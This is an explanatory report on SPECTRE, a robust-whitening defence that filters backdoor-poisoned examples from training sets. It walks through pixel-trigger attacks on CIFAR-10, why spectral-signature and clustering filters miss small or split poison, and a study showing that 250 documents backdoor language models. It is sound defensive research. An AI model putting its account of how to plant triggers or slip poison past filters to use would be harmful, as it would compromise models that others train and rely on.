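# SPECTRE, a backdoor defence based on robust whitening: how it works and how it has performed in tests

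## What is a backdoor attack, and how do defences search for the poisoned examples?

SPECTRE is a method for cleaning a training set that someone has tampered with. It looks for the examples that plant a hidden behaviour in a neural network and deletes them, so that the network can be retrained on the rest. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) introduced it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The name stands for "Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation".

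A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model then outputs a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class, but it works normally on other inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits when they had a certain sticker on them. Ordinary testing misses backdoors because only the attacker knows which mark to test with.

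### Trucks that come out as deer

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake trucks for deer. The attacker takes 125 truck photographs, changes the pixel at one fixed position in each to dark red, labels the photographs "deer" and adds them to the training set. The deer class now holds 5,125 images, 5,000 of deer and 125 of trucks.

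During training, the network learns to treat the pixel as evidence for "deer", because nothing else in those 125 pictures goes with that label. When Hayase and colleagues ran this test, the network labelled 63% of the pixel-stamped test images as deer, and 89% when there were 250 poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%, so a developer checking the model in the usual way would not have noticed the backdoor. The attack works even though the usual training routine flips and shifts images at random, which can move the pixel to any of 162 positions, about 16% of the picture.

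Researchers express the amount of poison in two ways. Hayase and colleagues define the poison fraction ε as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples in the target class, which here is 125/5,000, or 2.5%. Many others divide by the size of the whole training set, which gives about 0.25% for the same attack. A "1%" attack on CIFAR-10 by the second measure is therefore a 10% attack by the first.

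Anyone who looked at one of the 125 poisoned images would see a truck labelled as a deer, but finding them among 50,125 images is hard, and human checking is expensive. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images match their labels, so checking for wrong labels would not reveal them.

A backdoor attack can need very few poisoned examples even when the training set is huge. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Language models differ from the image classifiers in this report, but the result is a good reason to care about defences that work when only a tiny share of the data is poisoned.

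### Who controls what

Claims about a defence depend on a threat model, which states what the attacker and defender can each do. SPECTRE uses the one from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker has the training data, knows the network's architecture and training method, and can add poisoned examples. The defender, not the attacker, trains the model, using data that may be poisoned.

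Gu and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker, a malicious contractor who trains the network and may change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. SPECTRE does not help against this attacker, because a customer who downloads a finished model has no training set to filter.

The defender also has no trusted clean data in this threat model. That rules out many earlier defences, such as fitting an outlier detector on verified images or retraining a suspect network on them to remove the backdoor. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, think a defender can usually get a small clean set, say 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, if only by taking and labelling photographs in-house. That seems reasonable for photographs of everyday objects such as trucks, but it is less obvious for data that takes an expert to label.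 A defence that needs no clean data can be used in both situations. SPECTRE does need an estimate of how many poisoned examples to expect, and that estimate matters a lot.

### Looking inside the network

Defences like SPECTRE search the network's representations of the images rather than the raw images. As an image passes through a network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called that layer's activations. An image's representation is the list from one chosen hidden layer, usually a late one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on SPECTRE, this list has 4,096 entries, so each image becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

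These defences search a late layer of the network because training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label. A single red pixel accounts for only three of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, but by then the network has amplified it, because it predicts the label of every image that contains it. Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on the images, but the signal was too weak to detect, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts.

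Most defences of this type follow the same routine. The defender trains a network on the suspect data in the normal way, so it learns any backdoor too, and then examines its representations of the images in each class, one class at a time. If a class is the attacker's target, it contains many clean images and a few poisoned ones, and the representations of the poisoned images should sit somewhat apart. The defender deletes the images that appear to be poisoned and trains again from scratch on the rest.

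Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc workflow and criticise it because the defender lets the attack succeed and then hopes that the backdoored network will separate poisoned from clean examples clearly enough. It also requires an extra training run. But the defender ends up with a cleaned dataset, which is more useful than a repaired model. The developer can filter the data with a small network that takes little compute to train, then train any larger model on the result.

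### The spectral signatures defence

Tran and colleagues gave the routine its best-known form in 2018. The SPECTRE paper calls it the PCA defence, after principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. For a class with n images and representations h₁, …, hₙ, it works like this:

1. Compute the mean representation μ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ and subtract it from every hᵢ, so that the class is centred on zero.
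2. Find the unit vector v along which the centred points have the greatest variance. This is the top principal direction (the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred points).
3. Give each image the score τᵢ = |⟨hᵢ − μ, v⟩|, its distance from the mean as measured along v, on either side.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned images expected, and retrain from a random start.

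For example, in two dimensions, if a centred point is (3, 1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The component of the point at right angles to v does not affect the score.

The 2018 version squares the score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. More importantly in practice, Tran and colleagues delete images from every class, since they do not try to identify the target class. If the defender allows for 500 poisoned images, their method deletes 750 images from each of ten classes, or about 15% of the training set. Hayase and colleagues identify the target class first and delete images only from it. They run the PCA defence the same way when they compare it with their own.

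Tran and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a sufficient condition for v, the direction of greatest variance, to largely separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Suppose a fraction ε of all the images in the class, clean and poisoned together, are poisoned, and neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, then there is a cut-off along v such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

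Because ε is in the denominator, the lemma requires the two means to be further apart when a smaller fraction of the class is poisoned. With 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500, they must be about 8σ apart. With 125 in a class of 5,125, they must be nearly 16σ apart. The paper notes that the constant 6 is loose, and the defence may well work when the condition fails. Even so, an attacker can exploit this trend by poisoning fewer images.

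The other standard defence from 2018 is activation clustering, described by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. For each class, it compresses the last hidden layer's activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with the k-means algorithm. K-means returns two groups whether or not any examples are poisoned, so a further check is needed to tell whether either group is suspicious, such as whether one is much smaller than the other.

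### Keeping score

Two of the four measurements that recur throughout the literature are used to evaluate the filter. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that the defence deletes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it deletes by mistake. In the deer example, with 125 poisoned images, the defence deletes about 188 images. If these include all 125 poisoned images, the detection rate is 100%, but the defence has also deleted about 63 clean deer images, or 1.3% of the clean images in the class. It accepts this loss by deleting 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images, so that it can catch those that rank a little lower.

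The other two measure how the retrained model behaves. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs that truly belong to another class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero without lowering clean accuracy. The attack success rate should be compared with that of a network trained without poison, which also makes mistakes. In the 2018 experiments, such networks still put up to 8% of the triggered images in the target class.

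A high detection rate usually goes with a low attack success rate, but a defence can miss some poisoned images and still stop the attack. The model doesn't learn the backdoor if the number of poisoned images left in the training data is below a certain threshold, so the filter only has to remove enough of them to get below it.

### Where the 2018 defence stops working

By these measures, the spectral signatures defence looked very strong when it appeared. Tran and colleagues' main results covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 500, the filter left at most 7 behind. With 250, it left 57 in the worst case and none in half the cases, and after retraining the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's.

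That result does not hold in general. Qi and colleagues later ran the method against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and its detection rate ranged from 100% down to 1.1%. Activation clustering detected no poisoned images in six of the eleven. Researchers still use both as reference defences, but Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found that both can also fail when there is too much poison. When 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, the spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Tamang does not explain this, but a likely reason is that half of the target class is poison at that rate, so the class mean falls midway between the poisoned and clean images and both groups are equally far from it.

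SPECTRE was developed to address the opposite problem, too few poisoned examples. The table shows Hayase and colleagues' results for the PCA defence against the truck-to-deer pixel attack.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success, no defence | Poisoned images deleted | Attack success after defence and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% |
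| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% |
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% |

With 500 poisoned images, the defence misses 29, too few for the backdoor to work. With 250, it misses 147, which is enough. With 125 or 62, it deletes only genuine deer images and leaves all the poisoned ones in place.

In those two rows the attack succeeds more often after the defence than before it. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean images, but losing 188 deer images raises the poison fraction only from 2.5% to 2.6%, which is a weak explanation for a twenty-point jump. They trained one network per setting, so ordinary variation between runs may account for much of it. The defence still clearly failed in both rows, because the filter removed none of the poisoned images and so could not remove the backdoor.

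Hayase and colleagues summarise the gap as running from about 64 poisoned images, where the attack starts to work, to about 256, where the PCA defence starts to work. These figures are rounded to powers of two; the numbers they tested were 62, 125, 250 and so on. The PCA defence still failed at 250 and had recovered by 500, so 256 is a little generous to it and the true threshold lies somewhere between those two tests. The threshold also varies between attacks, since in 2018 the same method coped with 250 poisoned images for other triggers and other pairs of classes. For this attack, though, over a wide range there are enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor but too few to set the direction of greatest variance, which mostly follows ordinary differences among pictures of deer.

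## How does robust whitening make hidden poisoned examples stand out?

The spectral signatures defence searches only the direction of greatest variance, so it misses poisoned images that differ from the clean ones in some other direction. SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction and any extra variance probably comes from something else. The right rescaling depends on the spread of the clean images alone, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Most of the method is therefore devoted to estimating the clean images' spread from that mixture.

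Given the representations h₁, …, hₙ of the images in one class, SPECTRE does the following:

1. It subtracts the mean of all n representations and finds the k directions in which the centred points vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix U.
2. It projects each representation onto them, h̄ᵢ = Uᵀhᵢ, which leaves k numbers per image instead of 4,096.
3. It runs a robust estimator on the projected points to get the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ that the clean points would have on their own.
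4. It whitens every point, clean or poisoned: h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h̄ᵢ − μ̂).

It then scores the whitened points and deletes those with the highest scores.

The covariance Σ is a k-by-k matrix that records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The variance along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Multiplying the data by Σ^(−1/2) divides the coordinate along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis. If Σ is the covariance of the clean points, those points end up with variance 1 in every direction.

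### A large shift in a quiet direction

Pictures of deer differ in pose, background and lighting, and a network's representations carry some of that variation. Clean deer pictures don't contain the trigger, so their representations should vary little along the direction that the network uses for it. That would explain what Hayase and colleagues saw when they plotted a CIFAR-10 attack with 250 poisoned images and two trigger pixels. They could not tell poisoned images from clean ones on the two directions of greatest variance. The two groups were separate on the plane that best distinguishes them, but the representations varied less there, so a search for high variance would miss that plane. Hayase and colleagues report that this pattern is common in real data and attribute most of the PCA defence's failures in their tests to it.

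Suppose that 5,000 clean points in two dimensions have variance 100 on axis 1 and variance 1 on axis 2, so their standard deviations are 10 and 1. Another 125 poisoned points have the same spread but sit 5 units higher on axis 2. That shift is five clean standard deviations, so it would be easy to see along axis 2.

The PCA defence does not use axis 2, because the poison adds too little variance there. When a share π of the points sits at distance Δ from the rest, it adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. Here π is 125/5,125, or 2.44%, and Δ is 5, so the poison adds 0.0244 × 0.9756 × 25 ≈ 0.6. The total variance on axis 2 is then about 1.6, against 100 on axis 1. The defence therefore scores points along axis 1, where poisoned and clean points have the same distribution. If it deletes the 188 points with the highest scores, it catches about 5 of the 125 poisoned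 ones by chance.

In this example, more poison would not help the PCA defence either. Since π(1 − π) is never more than ¼, a shift of 5 can add at most 6.25 to the variance on axis 2. The example is harder than the real pixel attack, which the PCA defence does catch at 500 poisoned images, but the mechanism is the same.

### Whitening with the right covariance and with the wrong one

Whitening the points with the covariance of the clean data divides axis 1 by 10 and leaves axis 2 unchanged. A clean point at (30, 0), three standard deviations out, moves to (3, 0), and a poisoned point at (10, 5) moves to (1, 5). The clean point was farther from the centre before whitening, at 30 units against 11, but afterwards the poisoned point is farther out, at 5.1 against 3.

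Axis 2 is now the direction of greatest variance. If both groups follow normal distributions, deleting the 188 points furthest from the clean mean along axis 2 removes about 124 of the 125 poisoned points and 64 clean ones.

The obvious shortcut is to whiten with the ordinary covariance of all 5,125 points, which needs no robust estimator. But that covariance includes the variance that the poison added, so whitening divides it out again:

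| Data | Variance on axis 1 | Variance on axis 2 | Direction of greatest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | 100 | 1.6 | Axis 1 |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 1.6 | Axis 2 |
| Whitened with the covariance of all points | 1 | 1 | None |

In the last row, every direction has variance exactly 1, including those between the axes. The poisoned points are still about 4 units from the clean mean, but looking for directions of high variance cannot reveal them.

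Scoring the points by their distance from the centre instead would work in two dimensions but not in 100. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance of a clean point from the centre averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The poison's shift adds only about 15, so the two groups overlap heavily. Hayase and colleagues tried ordinary whitening with SPECTRE's own scoring method, and the combination worked against several strong attacks but missed most of the poison in many weaker ones.

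With more than two dimensions, the top variance after whitening with the clean covariance is 1 + π(1 − π)·ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is now the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The term ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the square of the shift measured in clean standard deviations. The result does not depend on how much the clean images vary in other directions. The formula assumes that the poisoned points have the same spread as the clean ones, which is often false, and SPECTRE's scoring step is meant to handle differences in spread.

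Whitening also makes the lemma of Tran and colleagues easier to satisfy. With 125 poisoned points, the lemma requires the two means to be nearly 16σ apart. That is about 157 units before whitening, when σ is 10, and about 16 afterwards, when σ is 1. The actual distance of 5 still falls short, but the two groups separate almost perfectly because the lemma has to hold for distributions of any shape, and normal distributions are much easier to separate than the worst case.

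### Estimating the covariance of points nobody has identified

SPECTRE can estimate the covariance of the clean points without first knowing which points are clean, because its estimator only has to remove the poisoned points that distort the estimate.

Robust estimation is easy in one dimension, since a few extreme values hardly move the median or the interquartile range. The classical extensions of these statistics to many dimensions are very hard to compute, and the faster substitutes become less accurate as the dimension grows. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues developed the estimator that SPECTRE uses, and they tested it in up to 400 dimensions for the mean and 100 for the covariance.

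Deleting the points furthest from the centre doesn't work in high dimensions, because every point is far from the centre. Whitened clean points in 4,096 dimensions lie about 64 units out, give or take 0.7. Shifting one of them by 5 in some direction increases its distance to only about 64.2. A single poisoned point therefore doesn't stand out, but 125 of them shifted the same way raise the variance in that direction by more than half.

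Diakonikolas and colleagues use this in a method they call filtering. The method finds a one-dimensional measurement on which the data vary more than clean data could, deletes the points in the tail of that measurement, and repeats until it finds no such measurement.

The simplest case is estimating a mean when the clean covariance is known to be the identity. The filter computes the covariance of all the points and finds the direction of greatest variance. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, it returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise, it measures each point's distance from the mean along that direction, finds a cut-off beyond which there are more points than expected from a Gaussian, deletes the points beyond it and starts again.

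Stopping when the variance looks normal is safe because a small group of points cannot move the mean much without inflating the variance. A share π of the points at distance Δ from the rest moves the mean by πΔ and adds roughly πΔ² to the variance. So if the excess variance is at most λ, the mean can be off by at most about √(πλ). In the two-axis example, the poison moves the mean on axis 2 by only 0.12 but raises the variance by 0.6, so it is easier to detect from the variance.

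For the covariance, the filter does the same thing with higher moments. Poison that distorts a variance shows up in fourth powers, so the filter looks for a quadratic polynomial of the data whose variance is too large. For data with mean zero in d dimensions, it works like this:

1. Compute the covariance Σ′ of the current points.
2. Delete any point x whose squared whitened length xᵀΣ′⁻¹x is enormous, meaning more than a constant times d log n.
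3. Whiten the points with Σ′. Among the quadratic polynomials that would have mean 0 and variance 1 on Gaussian data, find the one whose variance on the actual points is largest.
4. If that variance is close enough to 1, return Σ′.
5. Otherwise delete the points where the polynomial's value is too far from its median, and go back to step 1.

The filter begins with ordinary whitening, which erased the signal in the example, but the fourth moments recover it. The ordinary variance estimate for axis 2, measured from the clean mean, is 1.61. If y is the whitened coordinate, the polynomial p = (y² − 1)/√2 has variance 1 on Gaussian data, as it does on axis 1. On axis 2 its variance is about 3.7, because a few points lie far from the mean and the rest lie closer to it than Gaussian data would. A poisoned point at the center of the poisoned group has p ≈ 10, whereas a clean point one standard deviation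 from the mean has p ≈ −0.3.

Suppose the filter now deletes the points with p above 3.2, meaning those more than 3 clean standard deviations from the clean mean. That removes about 122 of the poisoned points and 14 clean ones. The new variance estimate on axis 2 is 0.98, close to the true value of 1, even though three poisoned points remain. With that estimate, whitening exposes the poison almost as well as it would with the exact clean covariance.

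The proof uses a looser cut-off for p, never below 10 ln(1/ε). This is about 37 when ε is 2.5%, so the filter would delete none of the poisoned points in the example. Diakonikolas and colleagues had the same problem with a naive implementation of their earlier algorithm, which deleted no outliers in many realistic cases. They fixed it by automatically tuning a constant in the cut-off until the filter deleted between half and one and a half times the expected share of bad points. The pseudocode in the SPECTRE paper uses the proof's cut-off, so anyone who reimplements the filter from the paper will probably need similar tuning.

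SPECTRE uses the filter only to get a good estimate of the covariance. It then whitens and scores every point, including those the filter set aside, to decide which to remove from the training set. This is sensible because filters can also throw out rare but genuine data, such as an unusual kind of deer photograph. In one test, Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Without noise, the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a rough map of Europe. The noise ruined the map and the filter largely restored it, but the filter also deleted data from some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, too few for the method to tell apart from noise.

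### Getting rid of the unknown mean

The covariance filter assumes that the clean data have mean zero, and the mean filter assumes that their covariance is the identity. Real data satisfy neither assumption, so estimating the mean or the covariance seems to require knowing the other first.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, solved this with a simple trick. Split the points into two halves, pair them off, and replace each pair with its difference divided by √2:

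x′ᵢ = (xᵢ − xₙ/₂₊ᵢ)/√2

If both points in a pair are clean, subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown mean, and dividing the difference by √2 keeps the covariance at Σ. But one poisoned point corrupts the whole pair, so pairing halves the number of data points and roughly doubles the corrupted share. In the example, the 5,125 points become 2,562 pairs, about 5% of which contain a poisoned point.

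In the example, pairing shrinks the shift from 5 to about 3.5 but doubles the share of the data that carries it, so the poison still adds about 0.6 to the variance on axis 2.

The covariance filter runs on the pairs and returns Σ̂. SPECTRE's estimator then uses Σ̂ to whiten the original points, so that their covariance is close to the identity. It runs the mean filter on the whitened points and converts the result back to the original units to get μ̂.

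### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues for the covariance covers Gaussian data with mean zero. An adversary may look at the clean sample and replace a share ε of it with any points at all. If the sample has at least on the order of d²/ε² points, times some logarithmic factors, then with probability at least 9/10 the algorithm returns an estimate Σ̂ with

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)).

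Whitening the estimate Σ̂ with the true covariance gives the matrix Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2), which would equal the identity I if the estimate were perfect. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the bound limits the error in all directions at once. For ε = 0.025, ε log(1/ε) is about 0.09. The theorem does not specify the constant in front, but 0.09 is well below the 0.6 that the poison adds in the example. The bound does not get worse as d grows.

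The pairing trick gives a similar result when the mean is unknown. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) prove that the estimated Gaussian is then within O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)) of the true one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Hayase and colleagues quote a slightly better bound for the mean, ε√log(1/ε), which in the original work applies when the covariance is known.

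This adversary is stronger than the one SPECTRE defends against, since a backdoor attacker adds images but does not directly choose their representations. The theorem's other requirements are much harder to meet.

### Five thousand images are not enough

In CIFAR-10 the representations have d = 4,096 dimensions. With ε = 0.025, the number of examples required, on the order of d²/ε², is about 27 billion, but the target class has only 5,000 clean ones. Steps 1 and 2 therefore project the representations onto fewer dimensions. If SPECTRE keeps k = 50 directions, the requirement falls to roughly 50²/0.025² = 4 million, still 800 times the number of clean examples. By the same formula, 5,000 examples would be enough for fewer than two dimensions, or about seven if the defender assumed 10% corruption and accepted a larger error.

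These figures make the guarantee look stronger than it is because they leave out the logarithms. The detailed version of the theorem includes a factor of log⁵(d/ε), which is about 25,000 for k = 50, and an unspecified constant. So the guarantee does not apply to SPECTRE as anyone uses it on CIFAR-10.

The d² comes largely from the search over polynomials. There are 1,275 quadratic terms (squares and products of coordinates) in 50 dimensions and 8.4 million in 4,096. With so many polynomials and few points, some will vary too much by chance. For 5,000 clean points in 50 dimensions, a rough calculation that treats the terms as independent gives the worst polynomial more than twice the variance it should have. In 100 dimensions it has about four times the proper variance, more than the 3.7 that the poison produced in the example. The filter would then start removing clean data.

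Some methods need a number of examples proportional to d instead of d², but they take exponential time. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound which suggests that no fast algorithm can work with nearly so few.

Projection also makes the computation feasible. The search for the worst polynomial is an eigenvalue problem on a d²-by-d² matrix, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while with 50 it has 6.25 million. Even in the small case, Hayase and colleagues compute only the matrix's products with vectors and never build the matrix itself, which made the search several orders of magnitude faster.

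The projection risks discarding the poison, because it keeps the directions of greatest variance and the poison lies in directions of low variance. In the two-axis example, k = 1 would keep axis 1 and discard the poison entirely. SPECTRE therefore needs a k large enough to include the poison's direction and small enough for the estimator to work, and it picks k separately for each dataset. The poison may also influence which directions the projection keeps. Hayase and colleagues tried replacing the ordinary projection with a robust one, and also tried learning the directions from one half of the data and projecting the other half. Neither change improved the results.

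### Why it can work without the guarantee

Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the estimator does much better than the theorem guarantees. In their covariance tests, with 5% corruption and up to 100 dimensions, they used only 0.5d/ε² points. For 100 dimensions that is 20,000 points, compared with 4 million for d²/ε². In the higher dimensions, the filter's error exceeded that of the clean points' own covariance by only about 0.0001, while the best competing method's error exceeded it by between 0.1 and 2.

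These tests are encouraging, but their conditions were easier than those SPECTRE has to handle. The clean data were exactly Gaussian, and the noise came from a few fixed distributions instead of a worst-case adversary. Even the reduced formula would require 40,000 points for k = 50 and ε = 0.025, eight times as many as a CIFAR-10 class contains.

SPECTRE also needs less than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is about the covariance of the distribution that the clean data came from. With 5,000 points in 50 dimensions, sampling error alone would put an estimate of that covariance off by about 0.7 in the theorem's norm, far more than 0.09. But SPECTRE is only trying to find poison among these particular images, so it needs only the covariance of the 5,000 clean ones. Whitening with that covariance gives the clean images variance 1 in every direction exactly, regardless of sampling error. Deleting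 the most distorting points gets close to this covariance, and the tests with synthetic data measured how close.

Hayase and colleagues checked this on real representations, for an attack with three trigger pixels and 500 poisoned images. They whitened the data with the true covariance of the clean images and, separately, with the robust estimate. They knew the true covariance because they had planted the poison themselves. Without whitening, none of the top eight directions separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. After whitening with the true covariance, the top direction separated them, and they remained separable with the robust estimate.

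The Gaussian assumption is probably the weaker point. The estimator treats the images as independent random draws even though the network was trained on them, and the network's activations need not follow a bell curve. The theorem for the mean extends to other distributions with similarly thin tails, but the covariance theorem is stated for Gaussians. Defences built on robust covariance estimation had no theoretical justification until 2022, when *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* gave one for a simplified setting. Hayase and colleagues found that when k is too large, the projection can include directions where the clean images have heavy tails. The filter then has too few examples to tell those tails from poison. In one of their attacks the estimate failed completely at k = 60, though another attack needed a larger k.

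## How does SPECTRE score examples and choose which class to clean?

After whitening, SPECTRE has to turn each point's k coordinates into a single number, so that it can rank the points and delete those at the top. It uses the quantum entropy score, or QUE score. For a whitened point h̃ᵢ, the score is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ) and α = 4.

The symbols mean the following:

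- Σ̃ = (1/n) Σ h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ is the covariance of all the whitened points in the class. It includes the poisoned points, unlike Σ̂, the estimate of the clean covariance that SPECTRE used for the whitening.
- I is the identity matrix. Clean points should have covariance I after whitening, so Σ̃ − I is the excess that the clean points do not account for.
- ‖Σ̃‖ is the variance along the direction of greatest variance. Dividing by ‖Σ̃‖ − 1 scales the excess so that its largest value is 1.
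- exp is the matrix exponential. It keeps a symmetric matrix's principal directions and replaces the value x along each one with eˣ.
- Tr(Q), the trace, is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.
- α controls how strongly the score favours the directions with the most excess variance.

The formula is easier to read one principal direction at a time. Let λⱼ be the variance of the whitened points along direction j, with λ₁ the largest, and let cⱼ be a point's coordinate along that direction. Then

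τ = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ², with wⱼ proportional to exp( α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1) ).

The score is a weighted average of the point's squared coordinates. With α = 4, the weights before scaling are 1 for a direction with variance 1, e⁴ ≈ 55 for the direction with the largest variance, and e² ≈ 7.4 for a direction whose variance exceeds 1 by half as much as the largest does.

In the two-axis example, the poisoned points are five clean standard deviations from the centre on axis 2. After whitening, the variance is 1 on axis 1 and about 1.6 on axis 2, so the weights are 1/55.6 ≈ 0.018 and 54.6/55.6 ≈ 0.982. The poisoned point at (1, 5) scores 0.018 × 1 + 0.982 × 25 ≈ 25, while clean points score 1 on average. The clean point at (3, 0) scores only 0.16, although it was farther from the centre than the poisoned point before whitening.

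The weights would be the same if the variance on axis 2 were 16 instead of 1.6, because the formula divides by the largest excess. This helps with weak attacks, since a small excess still gets nearly all the weight if no other direction has a comparable one. But the formula also gives a large weight to the top direction of a class that contains no poison, where the excess comes only from chance or a quirk of the pictures.

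### Where the score comes from

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced the score to speed up filters like the one SPECTRE uses to estimate the mean. Such a filter deletes outliers along one direction per round, so an adversary who spreads them over d perpendicular directions can force it to run up to d rounds. Dong and colleagues noted that when clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, outliers must be responsible for every direction with variance far above 1, so they wanted a score that covers all such directions at once.

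Their method spreads weights over directions by solving an optimisation problem:

maximise α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U), where U is a positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1.

Such a matrix is equivalent to a set of perpendicular directions with weights wⱼ that sum to 1. The term ⟨U, Σ⟩ is the weighted average of the variances along those directions, and S(U) = −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ is the entropy of the weights. The entropy is zero when one direction has all the weight and largest, at log k, when k directions share it equally. The variance term favours the directions of greatest variance, while the entropy term favours spreading the weight out. At the optimum, wⱼ is proportional to exp(αλⱼ), which gives the matrix exponential in the formula.

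The score's name comes from S(U), the von Neumann or quantum entropy. Physicists describe the state of a quantum system by a positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1 and use this entropy to measure how mixed the state is. SPECTRE uses only the mathematics, and the score can be computed on an ordinary computer.

For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues used the exponent αΣ/‖Σ‖. Hayase and colleagues first subtract the identity from Σ, which matters when the poison is weak. In the two-axis example, the original exponent would give axis 2 a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.98. With 98 more directions of variance 1, axis 2 would get about 4% of the weight under the original exponent and 36% under SPECTRE's. The two exponents give nearly the same weights when the top variance is very large.

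Dong and colleagues also had an easier task in their experiments, because they assumed a suitable whitening was available. In one test they took about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, added an artificial dead pixel to some, and whitened the data using about 5,000 fresh images from the same dataset. SPECTRE has to estimate its whitening from the poisoned data instead.

### The two extremes

At α = 0 every direction gets the same weight, and the score becomes ‖h̃‖²/k, the squared length of the point divided by the number of directions. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction v and the score becomes (vᵀh̃)², which gives the same ranking as applying the PCA defence to whitened data.

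Squared length works badly when the poisoned points differ from the clean ones in only one of many directions, because random variation in the other directions hides the shift. If the example had 100 whitened axes instead of two, deleting the 188 longest points would catch about 50 of the 125 poisoned ones. With α = 4, the poisoned points score about 9.9 on average and the clean ones score 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so deleting the 188 highest-scoring points catches about 124 of the poisoned ones.

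Projecting onto the top direction would work just as well in this example, but it fails when the poisoned points are spread over several directions. If their standard deviation along the top direction is 10 and they are centred on zero there, about 16% of them land within 2 units of the centre and look like clean points. If they are spread this way along three independent directions, only about 0.4% land within 2 units of the centre in all three, so a score that uses all three catches nearly all the poisoned points.

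Hayase and colleagues found both failures in real representations. They tested the score on *m*-way attacks, in which the attacker splits the poisoned images into *m* groups, stamps a different pixel on each group, and uses all *m* pixels together at test time. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after they deleted 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had planted.

| Attack | Images planted | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
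|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2-way, ε = 0.05 | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3-way, ε = 0.0124 | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the 1-way attack, the poisoned images varied a lot in many directions after whitening. The top direction was 35.7° away from the line between the clean and poisoned means, and projecting onto it did not separate the two groups. Squared length did, because the poisoned images were far from the centre in many directions.

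In the 3-way attack with 62 images, the poison had high variance along only one direction, so scoring along the top direction was enough. Squared length did worse partly because the whitening was imperfect. The robust estimate of the variance was too small in some directions, so the clean images kept extra variance there, which squared length includes along with the poison's.

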